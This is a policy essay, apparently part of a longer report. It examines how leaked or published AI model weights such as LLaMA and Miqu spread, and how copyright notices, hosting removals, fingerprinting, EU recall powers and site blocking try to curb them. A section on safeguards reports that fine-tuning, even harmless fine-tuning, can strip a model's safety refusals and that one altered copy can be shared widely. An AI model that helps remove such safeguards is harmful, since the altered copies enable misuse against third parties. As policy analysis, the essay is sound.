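Once weights are in circulation, a government could try copyright notices, orders to hosting sites, and fines for the developer before taking the harsher step of acting against private computers. The owners of three leaked models faced the same problem with fewer powers than a state has.

### Three leaks

NovelAI, a subscription service run by the American company Anlatan, generates stories and pictures. On 6 October 2022 somebody broke into its systems and took its source code and image model. People were soon sharing the files over BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. Anlatan responded with copyright notices, including one sent on 30 November to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. In it, Anlatan (2022) complained about a repository (a project folder)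 that linked to the leaked software and contained some of its code. Anlatan had already caught the same user once. It also listed 23 forks, or copies of a repository in other users' accounts. The repository's name advertised a version for computers with little video memory, so within eight weeks somebody had apparently repackaged the stolen software for ordinary users. GitHub could remove the links, but BitTorrent had no central host that Anlatan could ask to remove the files.

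Meta tried to control its LLaMA language models by choosing who received them. From 24 February 2023, researchers could apply for the weights if they accepted a non-commercial licence. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, a download link appeared a week later on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. CyberScoop reported that several torrents were soon available, and that someone had suggested on Meta's GitHub page adding one to the official download instructions.

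After the leak, Meta sent takedown requests. Hugging Face posted them publicly, and its chief executive warned users not to upload the weights, Vice reported. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl, which it accused of helping people to download the model. Meta's agent had reviewed what it called a "representative number of forks" and believed that all or most of them infringed. Under GitHub's rules, that claim was enough for GitHub to act against the whole network of 403 repositories. The model was still available by torrent. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking how the company had weighed the risks before sharing the model so widely. A month later, Meta made its next version, Llama 2, available for anyone to download.

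Mistral built a model from Llama 2 and gave it to a few customers. Around 28 January 2024, a user posted a compressed version on Hugging Face under the name Miqu, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. By 30 January another user had converted it into a format better suited to further training. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that a customer's "over-enthusiastic employee" had leaked an old, watermarked version, according to VentureBeat. He suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider attribution, and did not demand the model's removal. Many users were delighted. In the discussion, *Might consider attribution*, several asked Mistral to publish the original, uncompressed weights, since the leaked ones were already public. An angrier user objected that this would reward theft.

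The original upload, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, was still on Hugging Face about a year later. Meta and Anlatan tried to get copies removed and Mistral didn't, but all three models stayed in circulation. Meta's notices made its weights harder to find on the two most convenient sites, which may have mattered to people unwilling to use a torrent.

### Two leaks in 2026

Anthropic had two widely reported leaks in 2026, and neither appears to have exposed a model's weights. In March it accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in a software release. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) puts the leak at 500,000 lines and attributes it to a packaging error. Futurism's *Rules For Thee* notes that the code revealed techniques for making a model act as an autonomous agent but none of the weights.

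Anthropic sent a copyright request covering more than 8,000 copies. Press reports in April said that the request also took down lawful copies of Anthropic's own published repository, and that Anthropic then withdrew most of it. GitHub's handling of large fork networks makes such mistakes easy, because if a claimant asserts that most of the forks infringe, hundreds or thousands can disappear before anyone has checked each one. The harm to the owners is usually temporary because they can contest a removal, but they have to notice it and do the paperwork.

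The other incident, in April, involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using it since its release, and Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. Because the model stayed on servers, Anthropic could still find and close the accounts involved.

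### Copyright and licences

Copyright notices work quickly because, under American law, a website that promptly removes material when the owner complains avoids liability for hosting it. Most sites therefore don't wait for a court order. An owner can get a copy removed without first proving that the copyright exists, which helps AI companies because their claim to own model weights is uncertain.

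American copyright protects only works with a human author, and a training program, not a person, sets each weight. Developers can answer that people chose the data, designed the model and directed the training, but those choices affect the individual numbers only indirectly. Some people who share leaked models claim that the weights have no copyright owner because a machine produced them, as the uploader does in wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, the page for a model built from Miqu. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* argues, in a step it labels speculative, that if Claude wrote most of Anthropic's training software as well as Claude Code, the weights of the next Claude would be the product of a system with no human author.

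Court decisions about training data don't settle this. In a case authors brought against Meta, a judge called it "nonsensical" to treat the LLaMA models as an adaptation of the authors' books (Willison, 2023), but that remark concerned the authors' rights in the weights, not Meta's. A developer could also sue the leaker for stealing a trade secret, but that claim is harder to bring against strangers who downloaded the file after the secret was out.

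Even strong copyright protection would not help governments remove most of the models that worry them, because the developers published those models on purpose. Z.ai, for example, will not ask Hugging Face to remove GLM-5.3. A state would need its own legal power to act. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists options including bans on wide distribution and licences for firms that receive weights. It notes that some commenters consider publishing weights to be protected speech under the First Amendment, as some courts have held for software source code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein disputes that there is a general First Amendment right to publish weights.

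Licences give developers another claim, based on contract as well as copyright. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, consider licence terms hard to enforce, and cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited military use. Meta had more success against the Heretic Free Software Project, which it could identify. After a legal notice from Meta, the project removed altered Llama models from the repositories it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. The project could do nothing about copies that others had already made.

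### Hosting sites and cloud companies

The best measurements of removals come from image models, because sites have been banning some of them for years. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for image models whose makers advertised uses that such sites restrict, mostly sexual images and copies of protected characters. They found 23,947, counting each version and each copy separately. An AI system classified the models from their descriptions, with 90% accuracy when checked against human reviewers. About 41% were mirrors, copied from one site to another, and about 12% remained available after the original site had banned them.

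Civitai, the largest host of these models, tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. About 79% of the models in the study that the archive added in April were added that day. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new rules influenced developers' choice of site, but everything they found on the archive was a copy from somewhere else, so a few archivists copying in bulk would explain the jump at least as well. The number of such models added to Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

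The archive is vulnerable, though, because it depends on other companies for storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of its files to 942 Hugging Face repositories owned by only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could review that many accounts by hand, but it would first have to find them. A search for forbidden words would miss about 80% of the repositories, which had no description or an empty one.

Companies that run models for customers are easier to find. Two of them offered 3,930 of the models in the study, and the hosting company Featherless still listed a converted copy of Miqu in 2026, more than two years after the leak, on a page called *miqu-1-70b-sf*. A government could order such companies to stop offering a model. The order would affect most potential users of the largest language models, which need far more memory than a home computer has. It would have much less effect on the use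 of image models, many of which run on an ordinary graphics card.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

Exact fingerprints miss altered copies, but at least ten papers since 2024 have found that signs of a model's origin survive fine-tuning, merging or compression. *modelDNA* (2026) presents a method that looks for such signs by comparing samples of the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes, roughly 1% to 2% of the file at two bytes per weight, so checking a large site would be practical. It can also estimate the proportions of the different models in a merged one.

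The method's developers consider a false accusation worse than a missed match. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Scanning all of them with a test that wrongly matched one in a thousand would produce about 2,900 false accusations, probably more than the number of copies of any one banned model. A human would have to check each match before the site removed anything. The scan would also miss copies kept elsewhere, such as on private disks or in torrents.

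Watermarks are more useful for finding the leaker. A developer can give each customer a slightly different copy and trace a leaked one to its source. Mensch knew that a customer's employee had leaked Miqu, and Mistral may have found out from the watermark. Some makers of image models have improvised something similar in their models' descriptions. Wang and colleagues found 12 models whose descriptions included a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases. The phrases let the makers find unauthorised copies through a web search, and may also cause strictly moderated sites to delete them.

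### Orders to withdraw or recall a model

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models are scheduled to apply from August 2026. A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

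The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are finished products, but not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means keeping it off the market while it is still in the supply chain. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can do all of this quickly.

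The provider of an open-weight model could take down its own download page, ask hosting sites and cloud companies to remove their copies, and warn the businesses it knows to be using the model. It cannot disable copies on other people's machines. The provider therefore could not comply with an order for a complete recall, and the Commission would probably have to accept the steps it can take. National authorities could also act against products built on the model. Together, these measures might remove the model from most commercial services in Europe, but private copies would remain.

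According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release, so it emphasises safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to the businesses that build on a model. The Commission's power to demand a recall is probably most useful before release, as a threat to providers that could lose European customers. Providers with no business in Europe have much less reason to worry about it.

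### Making possession a crime

A state can also punish people for having a model. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to possess, make, adapt or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and the House of Lords was still considering it at the end of that year.

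The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the generator to do, so it doesn't cover an unmodified general image model, even though a skilled offender might be able to misuse one. This keeps the number of potential suspects small, but it also limits what the offence can achieve, since offenders mostly modify general models that remain lawful. Of the models Wang and colleagues counted, 95% were small add-on files that adapt a larger model, and anyone with suitable training images can make another.

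Police could use such a law without searching the population's computers. Many would-be offenders advertise openly. Wang and colleagues placed 1,105 models in a category for sexual depictions of minors, all found through keyword searches of public sites. Officers who seize a suspect's computer during an ordinary investigation of abuse images could also find a generator on it and add a charge. But the same bill would let border officers make a person unlock their phone and other devices if they reasonably suspect that person of posing a sexual risk to children. The government proposed this power alongside the possession offence, not after the offence had failed, so it is not an example of an enforcement-need slope.

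Extending the ban on possession to a model such as GLM-5.3 would be much harder to justify. An image generator adapted for child abuse has almost no lawful users except people testing whether safeguards work, and in November 2025 the government proposed an exemption for approved organisations to do this testing. GLM-5.3 has many lawful users, including security staff who want to find weaknesses before attackers do. A ban would make them all offenders unless they deleted their copies, and the police would have no simple way to tell who had done so.

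### Safeguards that survive modification

If a model's refusals survived fine-tuning, leaks and releases would be less dangerous and governments would have less reason to pursue copies. The evidence is mostly discouraging. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that even harmless fine-tuning on common datasets can accidentally weaken safety features. One person who removes the safeguards can share the altered model with everyone else. Labels that identify output as AI-generated have the same weakness. Z.ai employees helped write the framework, and the company publishes open-weight models and has a commercial interest in showing that their risks are manageable, so the framework's admissions on this point carry some weight.

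Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological threats from the data before initial training. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods, with no noticeable loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The experiments used fairly small models, and it isn't clear that the approach would work for hacking, where the dangerous knowledge overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

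A model's size also offers some protection. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. This protection against casual users ends once somebody publishes an altered version and a hosting company agrees to run it.

### Raising the cost of casual use

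No owner or website has managed to erase a popular model. Making one inconvenient is a more modest aim that could still prevent a good deal of harm if most potential users are not very determined. The best evidence on this is *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of a 4chan board where people ask for fake sexual images of real individuals. It covers 24,105 such images and videos collected over 41 days in early 2026, nearly 600 a day. Most of the models used to make them were open-weight and free to download.

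Even so, the people making requests generally lacked the skill to use the models themselves and waited for a small group of producers to do it. Hardware also seems to have mattered. Images outnumbered videos by about two to one, which Cui and colleagues attribute partly to cost, since a common video model needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and a common image model needs only 8. So modest obstacles keep many people from producing such material on their own.

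Efforts to remove released weights are less effective at limiting the harm. In one study, a single producer made 780 items, and more than half of all the material showed people who were not celebrities, who often have few means of responding. Someone who doesn't want to wait can use a commercial website, where prices start at about $0.06 an image. Closing those websites would probably do more to limit casual abuse than trying to remove every copy of the weights, and the businesses that run them need customers and a way to take payment.

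Removing the models themselves has had weaker effects. Cui and colleagues found that almost all the sexual models shared on the board came through one archive. They found that 63% of the models in that archive had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available through other links.

Sometimes a model falls out of use without any enforcement. The Miqu derivative with the copyright disclaimer had 28 downloads in a month in 2026, presumably because much better models had appeared. But people may keep using an old model if it is good enough for their purpose. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025).

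There is evidence that obstacles deter casual users, but it is indirect. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues counted how many people gave up when a site removed a model, and the figures around Civitai's rule change measure uploads, not use. It is also unclear how far this evidence applies to hacking, because a criminal group that expects to make money from an attack will put up with far more inconvenience than somebody looking for a free image.

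## Online copyright enforcement: from takedown notices to site blocking

The rule against copying music and films without permission has changed little since the 1990s, but far more people and companies now have to help enforce it. Copyright owners began with the websites that stored files. They then sued the makers and users of file-sharing programs, and later obtained court orders against internet providers. Most recently they have obtained orders against services whose only link to piracy is that pirates can use them. At several of these steps, they pointed to evasion of the previous measure. Copyright is therefore one of the longest records for testing the idea of an enforcement-need slope. Governments and copyright owners have dropped or cut back most measures against individual users, while measures against intermediaries have spread.

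### From websites to file-sharing companies

In the 1990s, a company that stored other people's files could not easily tell when it would be liable for them. The US Congress addressed this in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which created the takedown notices that Anlatan and Meta later used and protects hosts that obey them from liability. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the host may then restore the file after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner sues. Companies that only carry traffic, such as internet providers, have no files to remove, but to keep their protection they must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

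A takedown notice needs a host to act on it, but Napster, which appeared in 1999, did not store any music. The songs stayed on users' computers, and Napster's servers kept an index of which users had which songs. Record companies sued, and in February 2001 a federal appeals court held that Napster was probably liable because it knew about the copying and could act to stop it. Napster built a filter. According to Lessig's *Free Culture* (2004), the company told the trial court it could block 99.4% of transfers of the songs the owners had identified, but the court required it to block all of them. Napster went offline in July 2001. A record company can stay profitable while losing far more than 0.6% of its sales, so the court demanded much stricter enforcement than the purpose of the rule required.

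The next file-sharing programs had no central index. In April 2003 a trial court ruled that the companies behind two of them, Grokster and Morpheus, were not liable, because they had no control over what people did with the software after downloading it. The Supreme Court disagreed in June 2005. It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is responsible for the infringement that follows. Grokster closed that November, but file sharing continued. By then many people had moved to BitTorrent, for which dozens of programmers had written free software, and no company could switch it off.

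### Suing and warning individual users

The 2003 defeat helped push the record companies towards suing individual users. In September of that year their trade association, the RIAA, sued 261 people, and by the end of 2008 it had accused about 35,000. Most of them settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who went to trial, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs.

The lawsuits probably frightened some people. In surveys by the Pew Internet Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, but people also had a new reason to lie about it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by monitoring what more than 2,000 people were sharing. They found that the heaviest sharers cut back after the legal threats, but that plenty of music remained available. The RIAA announced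 in December 2008 that it would stop suing people in large numbers and seek the cooperation of internet providers.

This led to the Copyright Alert System, which five large American providers ran from February 2013. A customer could receive up to six alerts, after which the provider might slow the connection or make the customer read a page about copyright. Providers did not have to disconnect anyone. The providers and copyright owners ended the programme in January 2017. The film studios' association said the programme could not deal with hard-core repeat infringers. No independent study established whether it had reduced copying.

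France had chosen a harsher version, called graduated response. Under a law passed in May 2009, a new agency named Hadopi was to send two warnings and then cut off the subscriber's internet connection for up to a year. In June, the Constitutional Council struck out the agency's power to cut off connections. It treated internet access as part of the freedom of expression and held that only a court could take it away. It also objected that the law presumed subscribers guilty. That autumn, Parliament passed a second law that gave the power to judges instead.

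The figures in Wolters Kluwer's *Survey shows that the French graduated response fights online copyright infringement efficiently* cover October 2010 to October 2017:

| Stage | Number | Share of first warnings |
|---|---|---|
| First warnings | 9,427,718 | 100% |
| Second warnings | 846,018 | 9% |
| Users found to have continued after a second warning | 7,886 | 0.08% |
| Cases sent to prosecutors | 2,146 | 0.02% |
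| Sentences | 189 | 0.002% |

About one first warning in 50,000 led to a sentence. Horten, citing the agency's own report, noted that Hadopi's work led to a single disconnection in its first three years. The government abolished that penalty in July 2013 but kept the fines. The French site Next INpact calculated that by its tenth year the agency had cost taxpayers €82 million and brought in €87,000 in fines (TorrentFreak, 2020). Internet providers also had costs, since they had to match IP addresses to names. *State ordered to refund 900 000 euros to an IAP* (Blocman, 2016) describes how Bouygues Telecom went to France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to recover its expenses.

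Fines were never the main aim, so comparing costs with fines is a poor test of whether the system worked. Arcom, the regulator that absorbed Hadopi in 2022, defends the system as education. In *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025), a review for the National Assembly, Arcom reported that the use of peer-to-peer networks had fallen by 80% since 2009 and that 75% of warned subscribers did not reoffend. But the system monitored only peer-to-peer sharing, so somebody who switched to an illegal streaming site after a warning counts as a success in both figures. Arcom says many people did move to streaming and direct downloads.

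Independent researchers disagree about the law's effect. Danaher, Smith, Telang and Chen (2014) compared iTunes sales in France with sales in five other European countries. Once the public became aware of the law in spring 2009, French sales rose by 22.5% for songs and 25% for albums relative to the other countries. The gain was larger for heavily pirated genres such as rap, as expected if less piracy was the cause. The rise began more than a year before Hadopi sent its first warning, so publicity about the law, rather than the warnings, must have caused the early part of it. Arnold, Darmon, Dejean and Pénard (2014) surveyed about 2,000 French internet users and found that the law neither stopped people from pirating nor reduced how much they pirated. Survey answers are less reliable than sales records, but iTunes sales do not measure how much piracy remained, and both results could be true.

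In April 2026 the Conseil d'État ruled that the system breached EU law. The court explained in *Protecting copyright from piracy* that internet providers did not have to store identity data separately from other customer records, and that Arcom did not have to ask a judge or an independent body before linking a person's name, for a third time, to works they had allegedly copied. A list of somebody's films can reveal private matters such as their politics or sexuality. Arcom may still send the first two warnings if providers store the data properly, and the government can repair the rest with a new decree. EDRi's *Hadopi law (2009–2026)* (2026), which gives the challengers' side, describes the ruling more broadly, as a finding that the whole surveillance system violated fundamental rights.

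### Blocking websites

Suing a website's operator fails if nobody can find the operator. Newzbin was a members' site that indexed pirated films. In 2010 the English High Court found the company behind it liable for infringement. The company went into liquidation, and unknown people reopened the site from abroad as Newzbin2. Six film studios then asked the court to make BT, Britain's largest internet provider, block the site, and Mr Justice Arnold agreed in July 2011.

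Blocking Newzbin2 added little cost because BT already had a filter, Cleanfeed, which it had built to block images of child abuse. Using it for copyright partly put an existing power to a new purpose, so an enforcement-need slope alone would not explain it. The judge was much less concerned about leakage than the Napster court. He knew that users could get around the block and thought it would be justified even if it stopped only a minority of them. When Newzbin2 closed in November 2012, its operators complained, among other things, that payment companies would no longer deal with it.

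British courts later ordered many more blocks, which allowed Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang (2020) to compare small and large ones. They compared the browsing records of people who had visited the blocked sites beforehand with those of people who had not. When providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly went to other pirate sites or to VPN services, and did not use legal services more than before. When providers blocked 53 sites in 2014, the affected users pirated less and visited legal subscription sites 7% to 12% more. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 had similar results. The film industry's association gives money to the researchers' centre, but it would not have wanted them to find that the first block failed.

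Poort, Leenheer, van der Ham and Dumitru (2014) reached the same conclusion about The Pirate Bay. They surveyed consumers and monitored BitTorrent traffic after courts ordered Dutch providers to block the site. A few people said they downloaded less or had stopped, but the researchers found no lasting effect on the share of the population that downloaded illegally. In January 2014 an appeals court in The Hague lifted the order against two providers because it had not worked. Dutch courts reinstated the block in 2017, after further appeals.

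The British results suggest that the pressure to expand blocking was partly technical. Blocking one site sends its users to other pirate sites, while blocking dozens makes piracy inconvenient enough to change users' habits. The list of blocked sites also has to keep growing because new copies keep appearing. Arcom says France has blocked more than 13,000 domain names since 2022 and that the audience of illegal sites fell by 35% between 2021 and 2025. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show how much of that decline the blocks caused.

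In the United States, Congress considered site blocking but did not adopt it. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), introduced in the House of Representatives in October 2011, would have let the attorney general obtain orders requiring internet providers to block foreign pirate sites, and act against people who offered tools designed to get around the blocks. Engineers warned that the blocking would interfere with new security measures for internet addresses. On 18 January 2012, Wikipedia and thousands of other sites blacked out their pages in protest, and within two days the leaders of both chambers had postponed SOPA and its Senate counterpart indefinitely. Van der Sar reports in *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill* that blocking by internet providers was not under consideration again until January 2025.

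### Orders against DNS resolvers and VPNs

Many blocks work through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. An internet provider normally runs its own translation service, called a resolver, and can set it not to look up blocked names. A customer can get around this in a minute or so by switching to a free public resolver, such as Google's or Cloudflare's, in the computer's settings. VPNs get around most other blocks too, because the provider sees only a connection to the VPN company.

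French courts have closed these gaps one after another. In 2024 owners of sports rights told the Paris Judicial Court that public DNS resolvers helped people bypass the existing blocks, and the court ordered Google, Cloudflare and others to block the sites too. The owners then made the same argument about VPNs, TorrentFreak reported. In May 2025 the court ordered five VPN companies to block 203 domains until the end of the football season, according to The Connexion's *VPNs ordered to block illegal sports streaming sites in France*. TorrentFreak's *ProtonVPN Fights French Pirate Site Blockades, But Court Rejects Overblocking Fears* reports that ProtonVPN fought two further orders in January 2026 and lost on nearly every point, though the court did reject one of the domains. In April the Paris Court of Appeal confirmed that French law allows orders against DNS services, according to CNews'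 *США готовят закон о блокировке зарубежных «пиратских» сайтов* (2026), which mentions the ruling in an article about American plans. Another order that year, obtained by the Spanish football league, covered nearly all of Cloudflare's network, TorrentFreak reported.

Arcom found that 66% of people who use illegal services rely on VPNs or alternative resolvers to do so, which gives some support to the claim that these orders were technically necessary. But that figure leaves out everyone who met a block and gave up, so it makes the original blocks look less effective than they were. None of the evidence from France shows how much piracy the VPN orders have prevented.

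Arcom currently checks every illegal service that rightsholders report. Because a football match lasts only two hours, it also proposes automatic blocking in real time, with its staff checking the rightsholders' detection systems instead of each site. It has asked for the power to penalise companies that ignore its requests, and has suggested banning influencers from advertising VPNs as a way around blocks. For most other intermediaries, including app stores and payment companies, it prefers voluntary cooperation.

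Italy's Piracy Shield, which began operating in February 2024, aims to block a reported address within 30 minutes. Two years later it had disabled more than 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 IP addresses, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The regulator, AGCOM, invited Cloudflare to join in May 2024 and got no reply. That October it formally called on VPN companies, public DNS resolvers and search engines to take part, as PPC Land recounts. Cloudflare still refused, and AGCOM fined it €14,247,698.56. *Cloudflare record fine*, from heise online, dates the decision to the end of December 2025.

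Cloudflare argued that filtering its worldwide resolver would slow it down for everyone, but AGCOM rejected this objection, according to TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*. The company appealed in March 2026. In *Standing up for the open Internet*, its staff members Nemeroff and Terrell described the system as protecting large rightsholders at the expense of the wider internet. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* reported that an administrative court in Rome upheld the fine on 17 July and that Cloudflare said it would appeal again. In the same set of rulings, the court held that AGCOM can give orders to VPN and DNS companies anywhere in the world, because its authority depends on where the piracy has its effects. TecnoAndroid's *Piracy Shield, il TAR estende i blocchi a VPN e DNS esteri* points out that this authority does not ensure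 that foreign companies will obey.

### Unrelated websites in Spain

A single server often hosts many websites under one IP address, especially at companies such as Cloudflare, which deliver other firms' pages from their own machines. Blocking the address blocks all of those sites. In December 2024, a Barcelona court told Spanish internet providers to block addresses that carried illegal streams of LaLiga, the top football league. Blocking began in February 2025. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Crisis* reported that customers of two providers complained for about a week that seemingly random sites would not load. By March, the league's president was saying that about 3,000 addresses were blocked every weekend.

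The best measurements of the damage are in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*, by the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that tests for censorship with software on volunteers' devices. OONI compared connections from Spain and Germany between January and June 2026, and counted an address as blocked if, during a given hour, it nearly always failed from Spain and nearly always worked from Germany. Of 9.2 million popular domains, at least 554,507, or about 6%, used a blocked address at some point. During most match broadcasts, blocking between 4 and 20 addresses was enough to affect more than 400,000 domains. One address belonging to the website company Squarespace accounted for 18,592 domains.

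The domains included those of the Australian Senate, Greenpeace Argentina, several branches of Amnesty International and a court in Bergamo. TechRadar's *Spain's LaLiga blocks US government's Freedom.gov portal in piracy crackdown* reported that a US government website was also blocked. The disruption generally ended shortly after each match. OONI's total includes domains that may have stayed reachable through an unblocked address. For blocks before May, the researchers had to estimate which domains used which addresses. They may also have missed some blocks because they could not test every address.

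Cloudflare has taken its objections to Spain's Constitutional Court, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare wants to fix Spain’s blocking of illegal football streams*. The dispute widened in February 2026, when a Spanish court ordered NordVPN and ProtonVPN to block 16 websites without first hearing from either company, according to ThaiCERT's *Spanish Court Orders NordVPN and ProtonVPN to Block LaLiga Piracy Websites* (2026). In March, Bloomberg (2026) reported that Cloudflare and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, were due in court over alleged intellectual property crimes, although prosecutors had not brought formal charges.

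The Spanish blocks required only a few providers to act and did not involve inspecting anybody's computer, but they harmed website owners and readers who had nothing to do with football. A ban on model weights could have a similar effect. Since an internet provider cannot see which model a customer downloads from Hugging Face, it could block one model only by blocking the whole site, including its millions of other models.

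### The United States after Cox v. Sony

American record companies had one more legal argument, based on the 1998 condition that internet providers deal with repeat infringers. In 2018, a year after the alert system ended, Sony and other companies sued the provider Cox. They had sent it more than 163,000 infringement notices and argued that it kept repeat infringers as customers for the revenue while disconnecting people who did not pay their bills, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). A jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court later threw out part of the verdict and ordered a new decision on damages, but it left Cox liable for contributing to its customers' infringement.

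On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that too. A provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, meaning it encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it (test quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The Court unanimously held that knowing what customers do is not enough (Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026). American providers therefore have much less reason to disconnect people whom copyright owners accuse. Had the verdict stood, the risk of similar damages would have pushed them to disconnect people on accusations alone, without any new law.

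Congress has meanwhile returned to site blocking. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a leading opponent of SOPA in 2012, introduced a blocking bill in January 2025, more than a year before the Cox ruling. In September 2026 she and Senator Thom Tillis introduced a joint version, the DEFEND IP Act. Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents it as a measure against foreign piracy. The bill has more safeguards than the Spanish system. A federal court would first have to find that a foreign site exists mainly for piracy, then consider whether blocking is feasible and effective or whether something less burdensome would do. Orders would last a year. According to Van der Sar's *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers*, they would apply to internet providers with at least 50,000 subscribers and to public DNS resolvers with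 more than $100 million in annual revenue, but not to companies that only provide VPNs.

A competing bill from Representative Darrell Issa does cover VPNs if they have at least 100,000 monthly users in the United States. Van der Sar observes in *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries* that Issa's discussion draft of June 2025 mentioned only internet providers and resolvers, and that the bill does not explain the addition. French courts also extended blocking to VPNs, but Issa proposed doing so before the United States had blocked any site under such a law. He may have learned from Europe that people would use VPNs to get around the blocks. If so, he proposed the new power because he foresaw an enforcement problem, before any American rule had failed.

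Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, opposes both bills and argues that an order to a resolver used around the world would block sites for people in other countries. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned against SOPA, also opposes the DEFEND IP Act and attributes the return of site blocking partly to fading memories of that campaign. Film studios and record companies support the joint bill. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and neither Issa nor Tillis will be in the next one.

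### What legal streaming did to piracy

Music piracy fell sharply once people could hear almost everything in one place, either free with advertisements or for about the price of one album a month. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) compared changes in Spotify use with changes in illegal downloading across European countries, and estimated that every 47 additional streams meant one fewer illegally downloaded song. Streaming also replaced some purchases, so it added less to the industry's income than the drop in piracy might suggest. The EU's Intellectual Property Office found that visits to music piracy sites from the EU fell by roughly four-fifths between 2017 and 2020. By then France had abolished disconnection, and the lawsuits and alerts in the United States had ended, so harsher treatment of users is an unlikely explanation.

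In the enforcement formula, streaming lowered the share of people who tried to break the rule, which left officials with fewer violations to catch. Cheap access to hosted AI models might do something similar for a publication ban, because most people who want help with their work or code would have no reason to look for a forbidden file. It would not deter people who want the file because a hosted model refuses their requests.

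Video has gone less well. MUSO, a tracking company that sells anti-piracy services, counted 130 billion visits to pirate sites of all kinds in 2020 and 216 billion in 2024. One reason may be that viewers now need several subscriptions to see what they want. Sport is even more expensive, and in France 11% of internet users say they use illegal internet television services, which sell thousands of channels for a small fee. The newest and broadest blocking orders in France, Italy and Spain nearly all protect live sport. A live broadcast loses its value within hours, so a takedown that takes a day comes too late, and rightsholders ask for faster blocking at the expense of checks. Arcom credits legal supply as well as enforcement. The French football league's own channel, Ligue 1+, launched in 2025 and had more than a million subscribers within a month.

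## Copy-protection rules for devices

Copyright owners also tried to stop copying inside the machines people use to play music and films. They put locks on their own files, won a legal ban on tools for opening the locks, and in 2002 backed a bill, which failed, to build copy protection into almost every digital device sold in the United States. Phones and game consoles now restrict their owners more than most other devices do, though no law required their makers to lock them. Compulsory device checks have since returned in two state laws about 3D printers that can make guns.

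### Why one broken player is enough

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology in a file or device that limits copying or use. Typically, the seller encrypts a film and gives the key only to approved players. The player decrypts the film and shows it but does not save an unlocked copy. The customer has to own both the locked film and a machine containing the key, so someone who studies the machine closely enough can find the key or bypass the player's restrictions.

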